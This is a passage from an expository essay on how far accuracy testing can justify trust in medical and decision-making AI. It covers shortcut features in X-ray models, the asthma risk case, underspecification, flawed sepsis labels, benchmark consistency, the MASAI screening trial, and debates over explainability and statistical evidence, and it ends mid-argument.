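A model can also score well by using a shortcut feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the test data but not reliably elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

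The first figure was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the data. When the researchers scored each hospital's images separately, the AUC was 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai. The combined figure was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's, so knowing which hospital an image came from helped greatly in predicting the diagnosis. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

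Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of these two hospitals an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

The researchers tested whether the pneumonia networks relied on this by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. With equal pneumonia rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. A developer choosing between these two networks by internal score would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they include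 only 39 pneumonia cases, but chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapse could do well on X-rays from every hospital, but would still miss the collapse in a newly arrived emergency patient who has no tube yet.

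A change of equipment can affect a model's accuracy more than a change of institution. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a network for detecting COVID-19 worked across two institutions when their X-ray machines responded to radiation in the same way, but not across machines that responded differently. Petkovic (2022), in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, argues from cases like these that testers should always check whether the features a model uses make medical sense.

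### The asthma case

Some misleading features are genuine predictors. In the best-known case, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

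In a case Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, a model correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their death rate was lower because doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the treatment that made it true. Caruana and colleagues preferred a more transparent model in which doctors could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

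An ordinary test could not have exposed the danger, because the patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data. Low risk scores for asthmatic patients therefore counted as correct.

In a wider defence of well-tested black boxes, the philosopher Alex London replies that the model was not biased. A low score for asthmatic patients is right if the model is meant to predict who is most likely to die under the care hospitals now provide. A hospital could use such scores to find groups of patients who need more than standard care. The scores are wrong only as estimates of who would die without treatment, which could not be learned from the records because every patient had received some treatment. London argues that with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma without intensive care is dangerous. He concludes that developers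 should work out which judgments their data can support, validate the model for a specific decision, and restrict it to that decision.

This explains the mistake well, but people can follow the advice only if they notice that predicting deaths under current care and deciding whom to admit are different tasks. In this case people noticed because one of the models produced a rule they could read. Without that rule, the surest way to find out would have been the kind of trial London recommends, in which the model influences real decisions, and that would have put asthmatic patients at risk.

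### Equal scores, different models

Suppose that in a test set, nine in ten patients with pneumonia had their X-rays taken on a portable scanner, and nine in ten patients without it had theirs taken on a fixed one. A model that reads lungs correctly 90% of the time and a model that recognises only the scanner would both score 90%. At a clinic that has only a portable scanner, the second model would report pneumonia in every patient.

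Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Many different models can fit the training data and do about equally well on the test, and small chance differences in training can decide which one the developer gets. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google, who popularised the term in 2020, trained models to grade diabetic retinopathy, varying only the random numbers used in training. The models scored about the same on the standard test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

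Underspecification weakens the case for applying one version's validation result to the next. A model retrained by the same method may get the same test score and still behave differently in a clinic. Tests with a new camera or at a new hospital can reveal such differences, but only if someone has thought to test the conditions under which they appear.

### Errors in the reference standard

Epic's first sepsis program shows how much measured accuracy depends on the test oracle. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician responded, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the program learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, and alerts about those patients are of little use. The Michigan team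 used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

The 2026 study has a milder version of the same problem. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so a patient whom both the program and the doctors missed does not count as a miss. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

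When a reference standard contains mistakes, a system that repeats them will outscore one that is always right. Expert judgment is an unreliable standard in many fields. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on using AI to conduct exams, collects evidence on human examiners. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in strictness between examiners changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a computing study, 28 graders who shared a marking scheme agreed barely more than chance would predict.

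The answer keys of AI benchmarks can be wrong too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions that are easy for people but that some AI model had answered incorrectly. After they removed the questions that people found hard, 251 groups of related questions remained. They then discarded 115 of these groups, nearly half, after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, inaccurate answers and unreliable automatic grading. Selecting questions that a model had failed probably made such problems more common, because good models will appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong.

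For the questions that remained, the researchers had another AI model review the answers marked wrong, and it classified only about 3% of them as potentially correct. This review could not detect wrong answers that the answer key or the grader had accepted.

### What an average leaves out

An accuracy figure usually gives every case the same weight. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) warn in *CUBICS* that a single failure rate can hide failures in particular situations. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 1 in 20 in heavy rain, and that 2% of the pedestrians it encounters are in heavy rain. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 500, but half of the failures happen in the rain.

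They propose dividing the operating conditions into situations and keeping a separate estimate for each, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it. This takes a lot of data, because each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations. Three conditions, such as rain, wind and darkness, make eight situations, and ten make 1,024. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 in every situation would then take about 3 million tests without a failure, spread evenly across the situations.

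Patients also fall into subgroups, and Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis program's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major disparity beyond that. Such an audit is useful, but it covers only the groups that someone chose to compare.

Measured accuracy can leave out important cases. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as misses, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

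Some correct answers are also more useful than others. In the 2021 study, only 183 of the patients the program flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. An alert about one of these patients raises the AUC no more than an alert about someone whose doctors were already treating the infection.

### One try and many tries

Most tests of AI models report how often a model is right on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* also measures consistency. Its final version has 544 questions in groups of four similar variants. One is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

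| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try and averaged 86% on the 16-try measure. Some decline is unavoidable. If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The five models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

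Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can help with occasional errors but not with constant ones. Consulting a different model may not help either. In one group of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble. Knight and Leveson had earlier found that programs written by people also tend to fail together.

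Models with similar single-try scores can also have different weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 92.5%. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Hydrogen was fully consistent on 93% of the groups and Fable on 83%. On questions about pictures, Fable was fully consistent on 62% and Hydrogen on 48%. The samples were small, but someone choosing a model to read charts would learn little from the overall scores.

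These failure rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. The distinction between constant and occasional errors is still relevant to ordinary use. A medical program with a constant error would be wrong about the same kind of patient every time, so running it again would repeat the mistake.

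### Can past cases establish anything about future ones?

Wider and better testing can reduce all of these problems, but a finite record of past cases cannot logically guarantee that the next case will resemble them. David Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience in the eighteenth century, and Kim and Kang (2026) develop a version of it for machine learning in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*.

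Kim and Kang mainly criticize PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory that guarantees that a method, given enough examples, will very probably produce a model with a low error rate. For this guarantee, theorists assume that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no case influences another and that all of them come from the same unchanging source. Kim and Kang point out that no finite record implies this assumption, so theorists have to add it as an axiom. Under Kim and Kang's definition, a machine has learned a true probability only if its estimate converges on that probability and the machine can derive this convergence from mathematics and the recorded data alone.

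Kim and Kang also argue that the usual derivation of the guarantee is circular when a program has to learn a true probability. To count how often a program's forecasts of the chance of rain are wrong, one would need to know the true chance on each day. A day's weather is not enough to determine it, since a wet day is compatible with a chance of 30%, 50% or 90%. Assuming that the days are identically distributed removes this difficulty by treating the true chance as the same on all of them, but working out which days share the same chance was part of the program's task. The guarantee also follows from the assumption whatever the data are, so they conclude that the data play no part in justifying it.

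That conclusion would be too strong for validation studies. Kim and Kang's proof covers only targets that nobody can observe directly, whereas researchers in a retinopathy trial can count the errors by comparing each output with a panel's verdict. The assumption also implies only that IDx-DR has a single miss rate, not what that rate is. If the software had missed only two patients in its trial, the same assumption would have led to a very different estimate. But the assumption does include the claim that next year's miss rate will be the same as this year's, and the charge of circularity is fair on that point.

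The natural reply is that all empirical scientists rely on such assumptions and can give reasons for them. Researchers who draw patients at random from a large population make the sample independent and identically distributed by design, at least for that population at that time. They can look for changes by comparing data from different months, clinics and machines. They may also have reason to expect conditions to stay the same, for example if every clinic uses the same camera and procedure. The assumption can fail these checks, as it did for the sepsis program and the pneumonia network, so it can be tested against evidence.

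This reply defends the practice but doesn't close the logical gap, because each of those reasons also relies on past experience. For example, a matching camera is a reason for confidence only if cameras keep working as they have so far. No number of such reasons provides the derivation that Kim and Kang require.

Probably no forecast could meet Kim and Kang's standard, though. Their example of a learnable probability is the frequency of a sentence in a finite collection of everything people have said or written up to a given moment. A machine can work that out by counting, because there is nothing left to predict, but a clinic's next patient is always outside the data already collected. Kim and Kang acknowledge that their result does not extend to sentences outside their collection, and that PAC learning is very useful in practice.

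No forecast can meet a requirement to prove that future cases will resemble past ones, whether it is based on a clinical trial, a doctor's experience or an engineer's theory, so the requirement cannot help a clinic choose between forecasts. It is more useful to compare how strong the reasons are for expecting that resemblance. Those reasons have to come from knowledge of the patients, the equipment and how the system reaches its answers, because a sensitivity of 87% does not provide any.

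## Is a well-tested black box good enough?

Alex London made the best-known argument that a well-tested black box is good enough, writing about medicine in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They describe London as the figurehead of the camp that puts accuracy first. The figurehead of the other camp is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would add explicability to the four standard principles of medical ethics (autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm).

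### London's argument

London argues that doctors often can't explain their decisions the way structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand. Engineers understand the causes well enough to calculate what a longer span or a heavier load would do. Many people expect the same kind of explanation from doctors, and a black box can't provide it either.

One premise is that medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but many women had mutilating surgery because of it before clinical trials showed it was false. A mistaken theory also led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. Even today, about nine in ten drugs that enter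 development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there.

A further premise is that a good trial can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Trials can also show that a promising theory is wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplement were getting more cancer and dying more often.

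London adds that doctors' own judgement is partly a black box. Patients are often older or sicker than the people in trials, so doctors use their experience to adjust the trial results, in ways they can't fully explain and that another doctor might not share. Researchers can at least run a program on thousands of cases and count its mistakes.

If a simple, readable program finds 80 of every 100 cancers and a black box finds 87, a hospital that insists on the readable one misses seven more cancers in every 100. London writes that without evidence of a benefit that makes up for the lower accuracy, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

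London does not think a high test score is enough, though. Developers should test a system on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure results patients care about. Regulators should approve it for named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

The argument also applies only where the black box is more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks simpler models can usually match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical records often do. Where Rudin is right, choosing a model that people can understand does not lead to more deaths.

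### What a randomised trial can show

Breast screening has produced the kind of evidence London asks for. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by a program called Transpara. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marks suspicious areas for radiologists. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

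The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a clear screening result and the next round. They tend to be aggressive, and they include the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, brings these results together with the trial's earlier reports.

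| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. That reduction alone would justify the change for a health service short of radiologists, if patients were no worse off.

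MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out a result more than 20% worse than standard care. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support could therefore have done anything from cutting interval cancers by 35% to raising them by 18%, and the trial succeeded because 18% is within the 20% margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI support against 93 without it, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* called MASAI a milestone but noted that this reduction was not statistically significant.

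If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need to be more than five times as large to distinguish that reduction from chance. England has just begun a trial on this scale, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has started.

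An earlier study by MASAI's lead investigator shows what a trial adds to a test of accuracy. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancer. Radiologists then checked whether it had marked the right place. This method can show that the software would have flagged a cancer, but not whether a radiologist would have believed the flag and called the woman back. It also can't show how many healthy women the software would have flagged, since every woman in the study had cancer. MASAI measured the result of the whole process, including the radiologists' reactions. Because the trial assigned women to AI support at random, the researchers could also attribute the higher detection rate to the new way of reading, without knowing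 how Transpara arrives at its scores.

A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it helps the people who use it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors without it scored 74%, and doctors with access to it scored 76%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance.

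None of MASAI's analyses covered overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The published sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be overdiagnoses. The European panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a harmless, slow-growing cancer could look the same, and only longer follow-up can show whether the panel is right.

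A trial also supports conclusions only about the comparison it makes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI system selected women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is good evidence for scanning the women the AI selects, but weaker evidence for the AI itself, because another way of selecting high-risk women might have worked as well.

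### Can a reliable process justify a belief?

London's argument is about good medical practice, but a philosophical theory called computational reliabilism reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could check. They built on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. By the same reasoning, people can be justified in believing the output of a reliable computation even if they can't follow its steps.

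The difficulty is knowing which computations are reliable. On Goldman's view, a person can have a justified belief without being able to show that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists have to defend their methods. They list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match observations
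- robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models give the same result
- the record of similar methods, including their failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence on its own

Anyone who relies on one of these sources must also have reasons to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs.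 Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to anything researchers know about why people commit crimes.

Durán therefore groups the evidence for reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and error rates. The second is scientific practice, which covers whether the system properly uses established concepts and expert knowledge. The third is social, and includes replication and open criticism by other researchers.

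A defender of testing could reply that Wu and Zhang simply ran a bad test. Their labels recorded who had been convicted or was wanted by the police, not who had committed a crime, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of faces. This seems right, but exposing the problem with the labels required knowledge of how people come to be convicted, which more photographs labelled in the same way would not have provided.

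Computational reliabilism therefore defends black boxes, but not on statistical grounds alone. It asks people to establish a statistical claim, that the system is right most of the time, though much of the evidence for this claim comes from knowledge of the subject, the data and the way the developers worked. Similarly, in conservative Bayesian inference, most of the assurance came from the confidence engineers had before testing began.

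The theory is also vague in ways that matter when errors are dangerous. Durán offers no method for weighing the types of evidence when they conflict, and "most of the time" sets no particular standard. It is also not always clear which process has to be reliable. Where one patient in ten has the disease, IDx-DR gives the correct result for about 89% of patients, even though most of its "detected" results are wrong. A doctor who believes a "detected" result is therefore relying on a process that is reliable if we count all of the system's results, but unreliable if we count only the "detected" ones.

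### Is software like a drug?

Critics have attacked the comparison with aspirin and lithium because a drug's effects carry over between hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. Blackman and Veerapen's examples include a retinopathy program that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

The recent paper *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five English screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, but its specificity was slightly lower. Both sensitivity figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so learned of cancers that nobody had seen at the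 time. When the researchers ran the system on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a distribution shift and had to reset the threshold at which it flags a mammogram.

Software also changes, whereas a drug such as aspirin remains the same compound for decades. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and its maker has since produced version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the two on cases from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would therefore read more of these cases. The newer version seems better on this measure, but no randomised trial has shown that it leads to better results for patients.

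Blackman and Veerapen reply that these are problems with the quality of a model and its training data, and that an explanation would not necessarily solve them, since a model can give a plausible explanation and still be wrong. The English study supports this reply, because the researchers found the shift by measuring it. Blackman and Veerapen also answer the objection that a doctor prescribing lithium at least knows what the decision is based on, and would hesitate if the patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. A doctor can also compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, if the developer discloses who they were.

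This reply works better for age and ethnicity than for differences that a doctor would not think to check, such as how an X-ray machine responds to radiation. The drug comparison is weaker here than London suggests. Nobody fully knows how lithium works, but doctors have general reasons to expect one human body to respond to it much as another does, and no comparable reason to expect a neural network to cope with another hospital's images. A trial of the same quality therefore justifies less confidence in a model than in a drug outside the place where researchers tested it, so hospitals also have to test and monitor the model locally.

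Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also question the comparison with drugs in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They argue that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the operator needs some knowledge of how the machine works to control its failures. They add that doctors' willingness to use treatments they don't understand may be a problem to solve rather than a standard to copy.

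### When the doctor and the system disagree

Most medical AI advises a doctor, who has to decide what to do when the advice looks wrong. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 85% of cases and a program in 90%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 220 of 1,000 cases, and the program will be right in 135 of those and the doctor in 85.

If the doctor knows only these accuracy figures, the best policy is to always accept the program's answer, which gives 900 correct decisions. A doctor who could tell who was right in each disagreement would make 985 correct decisions. The track record doesn't help the doctor tell these cases apart, because it is the same in all of them. A doctor who guesses badly about when to overrule the program could make fewer than 900 correct decisions.

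Doctors seem to find this hard. Sánchez reports that people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that even doctors with training in AI followed its mistaken advice, although this evidence comes from small or single studies. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on the opposite error, "algorithmic aversion", in which people keep rejecting a system's advice even though they would do better to follow it. This is more common among experts and among people who find the system opaque or have seen it make a mistake. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate system that doctors understand could sometimes be better for patients than a more accurate one that they misuse.

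That is a good objection to choosing systems by accuracy alone, but it gives no reason to doubt a trial like MASAI. If doctors ignore good advice or follow bad advice, patients' outcomes will reflect it. Researchers could settle the dispute for a given task by randomly assigning patients to care that uses either a readable model or a black box, and London would presumably accept the result.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply computational reliabilism to the doctor and program as a team. Researchers call a team complementary if it makes fewer errors than either the person or the AI would alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat a history of complementarity as one indicator that a team is reliable. They accept that a poor doctor and a poor program can be complementary and still do badly, and that nobody can calculate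 complementarity until the right answers are known. MASAI could not test for it, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the program alone.

Blackman and Veerapen think that many critics confuse using an unexplained system with handing the decision over to it. They find the case against fully autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against those that advise a doctor. IDx-DR is autonomous, so it is the kind they worry about more. It avoids the problem of disagreement only because no doctor makes the diagnosis alongside it.

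### Trials, explanations or both

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between trials and explanations a "false dichotomy". They agree that explanations can't replace trials and think thorough testing should be the default. Whether a system also needs to be explainable depends on its use. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction may not need explanations, but a program that predicts complications may need them if doctors have to judge the reasons for its predictions.

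Cinà and colleagues also point out that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. The MASAI trial, for example, began enrolling women in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use explanations to filter out medically implausible models before they reach a trial.

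London and Cinà and colleagues both use the high failure rate of new drugs to support their positions. London argues that it shows a plausible theory is weak evidence that a drug will work. Cinà and colleagues see it as a reason not to fill the trial system with products whose workings are entirely unknown. London could reply that filtering models by plausibility will reject some that work and pass some that don't, just as surgeons' sense of what was plausible misled them about mastectomy.

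However, the surgeons were wrong about the disease, and an explanation of a model need not involve any theory of disease. If a pneumonia network relies on hospital markers, that would be a reason for concern whatever the truth about pneumonia. In the asthma case, too, a readable rule revealed a danger that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. London's examples therefore show that an explanation is not enough to justify using a system, but not that developers can safely do without one. The more practical difficulty is that explanations of black boxes may be inaccurate, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge.

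### What clinicians say they need

In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most said they did not need to know how an algorithm reached its answer as long as its accuracy was high. One emergency doctor wanted "to know less" because the job already involved too much to keep track of. A few wanted explanations so they could learn a system's weaknesses or reassure patients.

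The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the researchers were developing their own explainable ECG algorithm, so they had no obvious motive to understate the demand for one. The public may have similar priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which people were less likely to value explanation over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

The clinicians were describing a future system whose accuracy they could take for granted. They did not trust the software they already had, which one called "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned early in their training to ignore it. A junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when a machine reported a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, that the doctor could not find on the trace. With a published error rate, the doctor would have known how often such reports are wrong, but not where to look on this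 trace.

Many of the clinicians did like software that coloured the part of the trace it had used. This could have shown the junior doctor where to look, but it could also make a mistake more convincing. One trainee anaesthetist said that seeing a section highlighted "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws".

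## Can a system's accuracy justify a decision about one person?

In a prison yard, 99 of 100 prisoners attack and kill the only guard. One takes no part, but there is no evidence of which one it was, so each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. Most scholars think a court should not convict any of them on that figure alone, as Holm notes in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (2023). Yet most would accept a conviction if a witness who is right 95% of the time testified that a particular prisoner joined in, although the risk of error would be five times as high.

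*Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) discusses a civil version of the puzzle. A taxi hits a woman at night, and she cannot make out its colour. Red Taxi runs 75% of the taxis in town and Green Taxi runs the rest. To win damages from Red Taxi, she only has to show that the taxi more likely than not belonged to the company. Its market share seems to show this, but most people think she should lose.

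*Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* describes a 1992 study in which the psychologist Gary Wells gave people, including trial judges, similar cases about buses. Most people, and most of the judges, would find against a bus company when a witness identified its bus, but not when the only evidence was the company's share of the traffic.

The 99% and the 75% are purely statistical evidence, because they show only how common a feature is in a group. An AI system's accuracy looks like the same kind of evidence. If a program is right about 99% of patients, any given patient could still be in the 1% it gets wrong.

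### What the statistics lack

In 1986, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that Red Taxi's market share falls short as evidence because it has no causal connection to the collision. Eyewitness testimony can have that connection. If a red taxi hit the woman, the collision caused a witness to see it and later testify.

The prison yard fits this account less well. If one of the guilty prisoners had refused to join in, 98 prisoners would have attacked the guard instead of 99, so each attacker's conduct helped cause the statistic. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, uses this point against Thomson. Schmidt and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. If the witness was mistaken and the taxi was green, no red taxi caused the testimony, so on Thomson's account it was never the right kind of evidence. A court would therefore have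 to know whether the taxi was red before it could tell whether the testimony was the right kind of evidence.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in 2012, which they called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably would not have held it had it been false, which is different from the sensitivity of a medical test. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery has almost certainly lost, but most people would say that this person doesn't know it until the newspaper prints the winning number, even if misprints are as rare as wins. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have shown it, but the odds would have been the same.

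In the prison yard, a court willing to convict at 99% would presumably also convict at 98%, so it would still have believed the prisoner guilty if he had been innocent. A witness would probably not have described an attack by a prisoner who stood aside. But a mistaken witness is a problem for this test too, because the prisoner is then actually innocent and the court believes him guilty. Enoch and colleagues answer that the test applies to evidence when it is correct. Schmidt and colleagues find this answer less convincing than an account that covers both correct and mistaken evidence from the start.

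It is also unclear why courts should care about sensitivity if ignoring it would produce more correct verdicts. Enoch and colleagues accept this objection and argue from incentives instead. A prisoner who expects punishment merely for being in the yard has less reason to stay out of the attack. Chiao replies that the size of this effect is an empirical question, since few people know how courts treat statistics and many would not attack a guard anyway.

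Martin Smith's 2018 account avoids the problem of the mistaken witness. Evidence gives "normic support" to a claim if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If the witness is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as poor light, a lie or a faulty memory, whereas a prisoner from the yard could be innocent without any further explanation, because one of the prisoners had to be. A court can apply this test without already knowing who is guilty.

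DNA evidence is the main difficulty for Smith. Police sometimes identify a suspect only because a sample from a crime scene matches a profile in a database. A coincidental match may be extremely unlikely, but like a lottery win it needs no special explanation. Smith's standard therefore seems to rule out convictions that courts already accept. Ross (2021) cites several in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, including an Irish case in which the expert put the chance of a random match at one in a billion. Judges have rejected some prosecutions of this kind, but for reasons specific to each case. In one, five or six people in the UK might have fitted the profile, and in another the suspect's brother might have been responsible.

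### Holm's argument against deciding by algorithm

Holm extends the puzzle from verdicts to loans, child protection and medical care. Suppose a bank lends to people with full-time jobs, and an algorithm predicts with 95% accuracy who has one. In Holm's view, what entitles an applicant to the loan is having the job, and the prediction is only evidence of it. The argument runs as follows:

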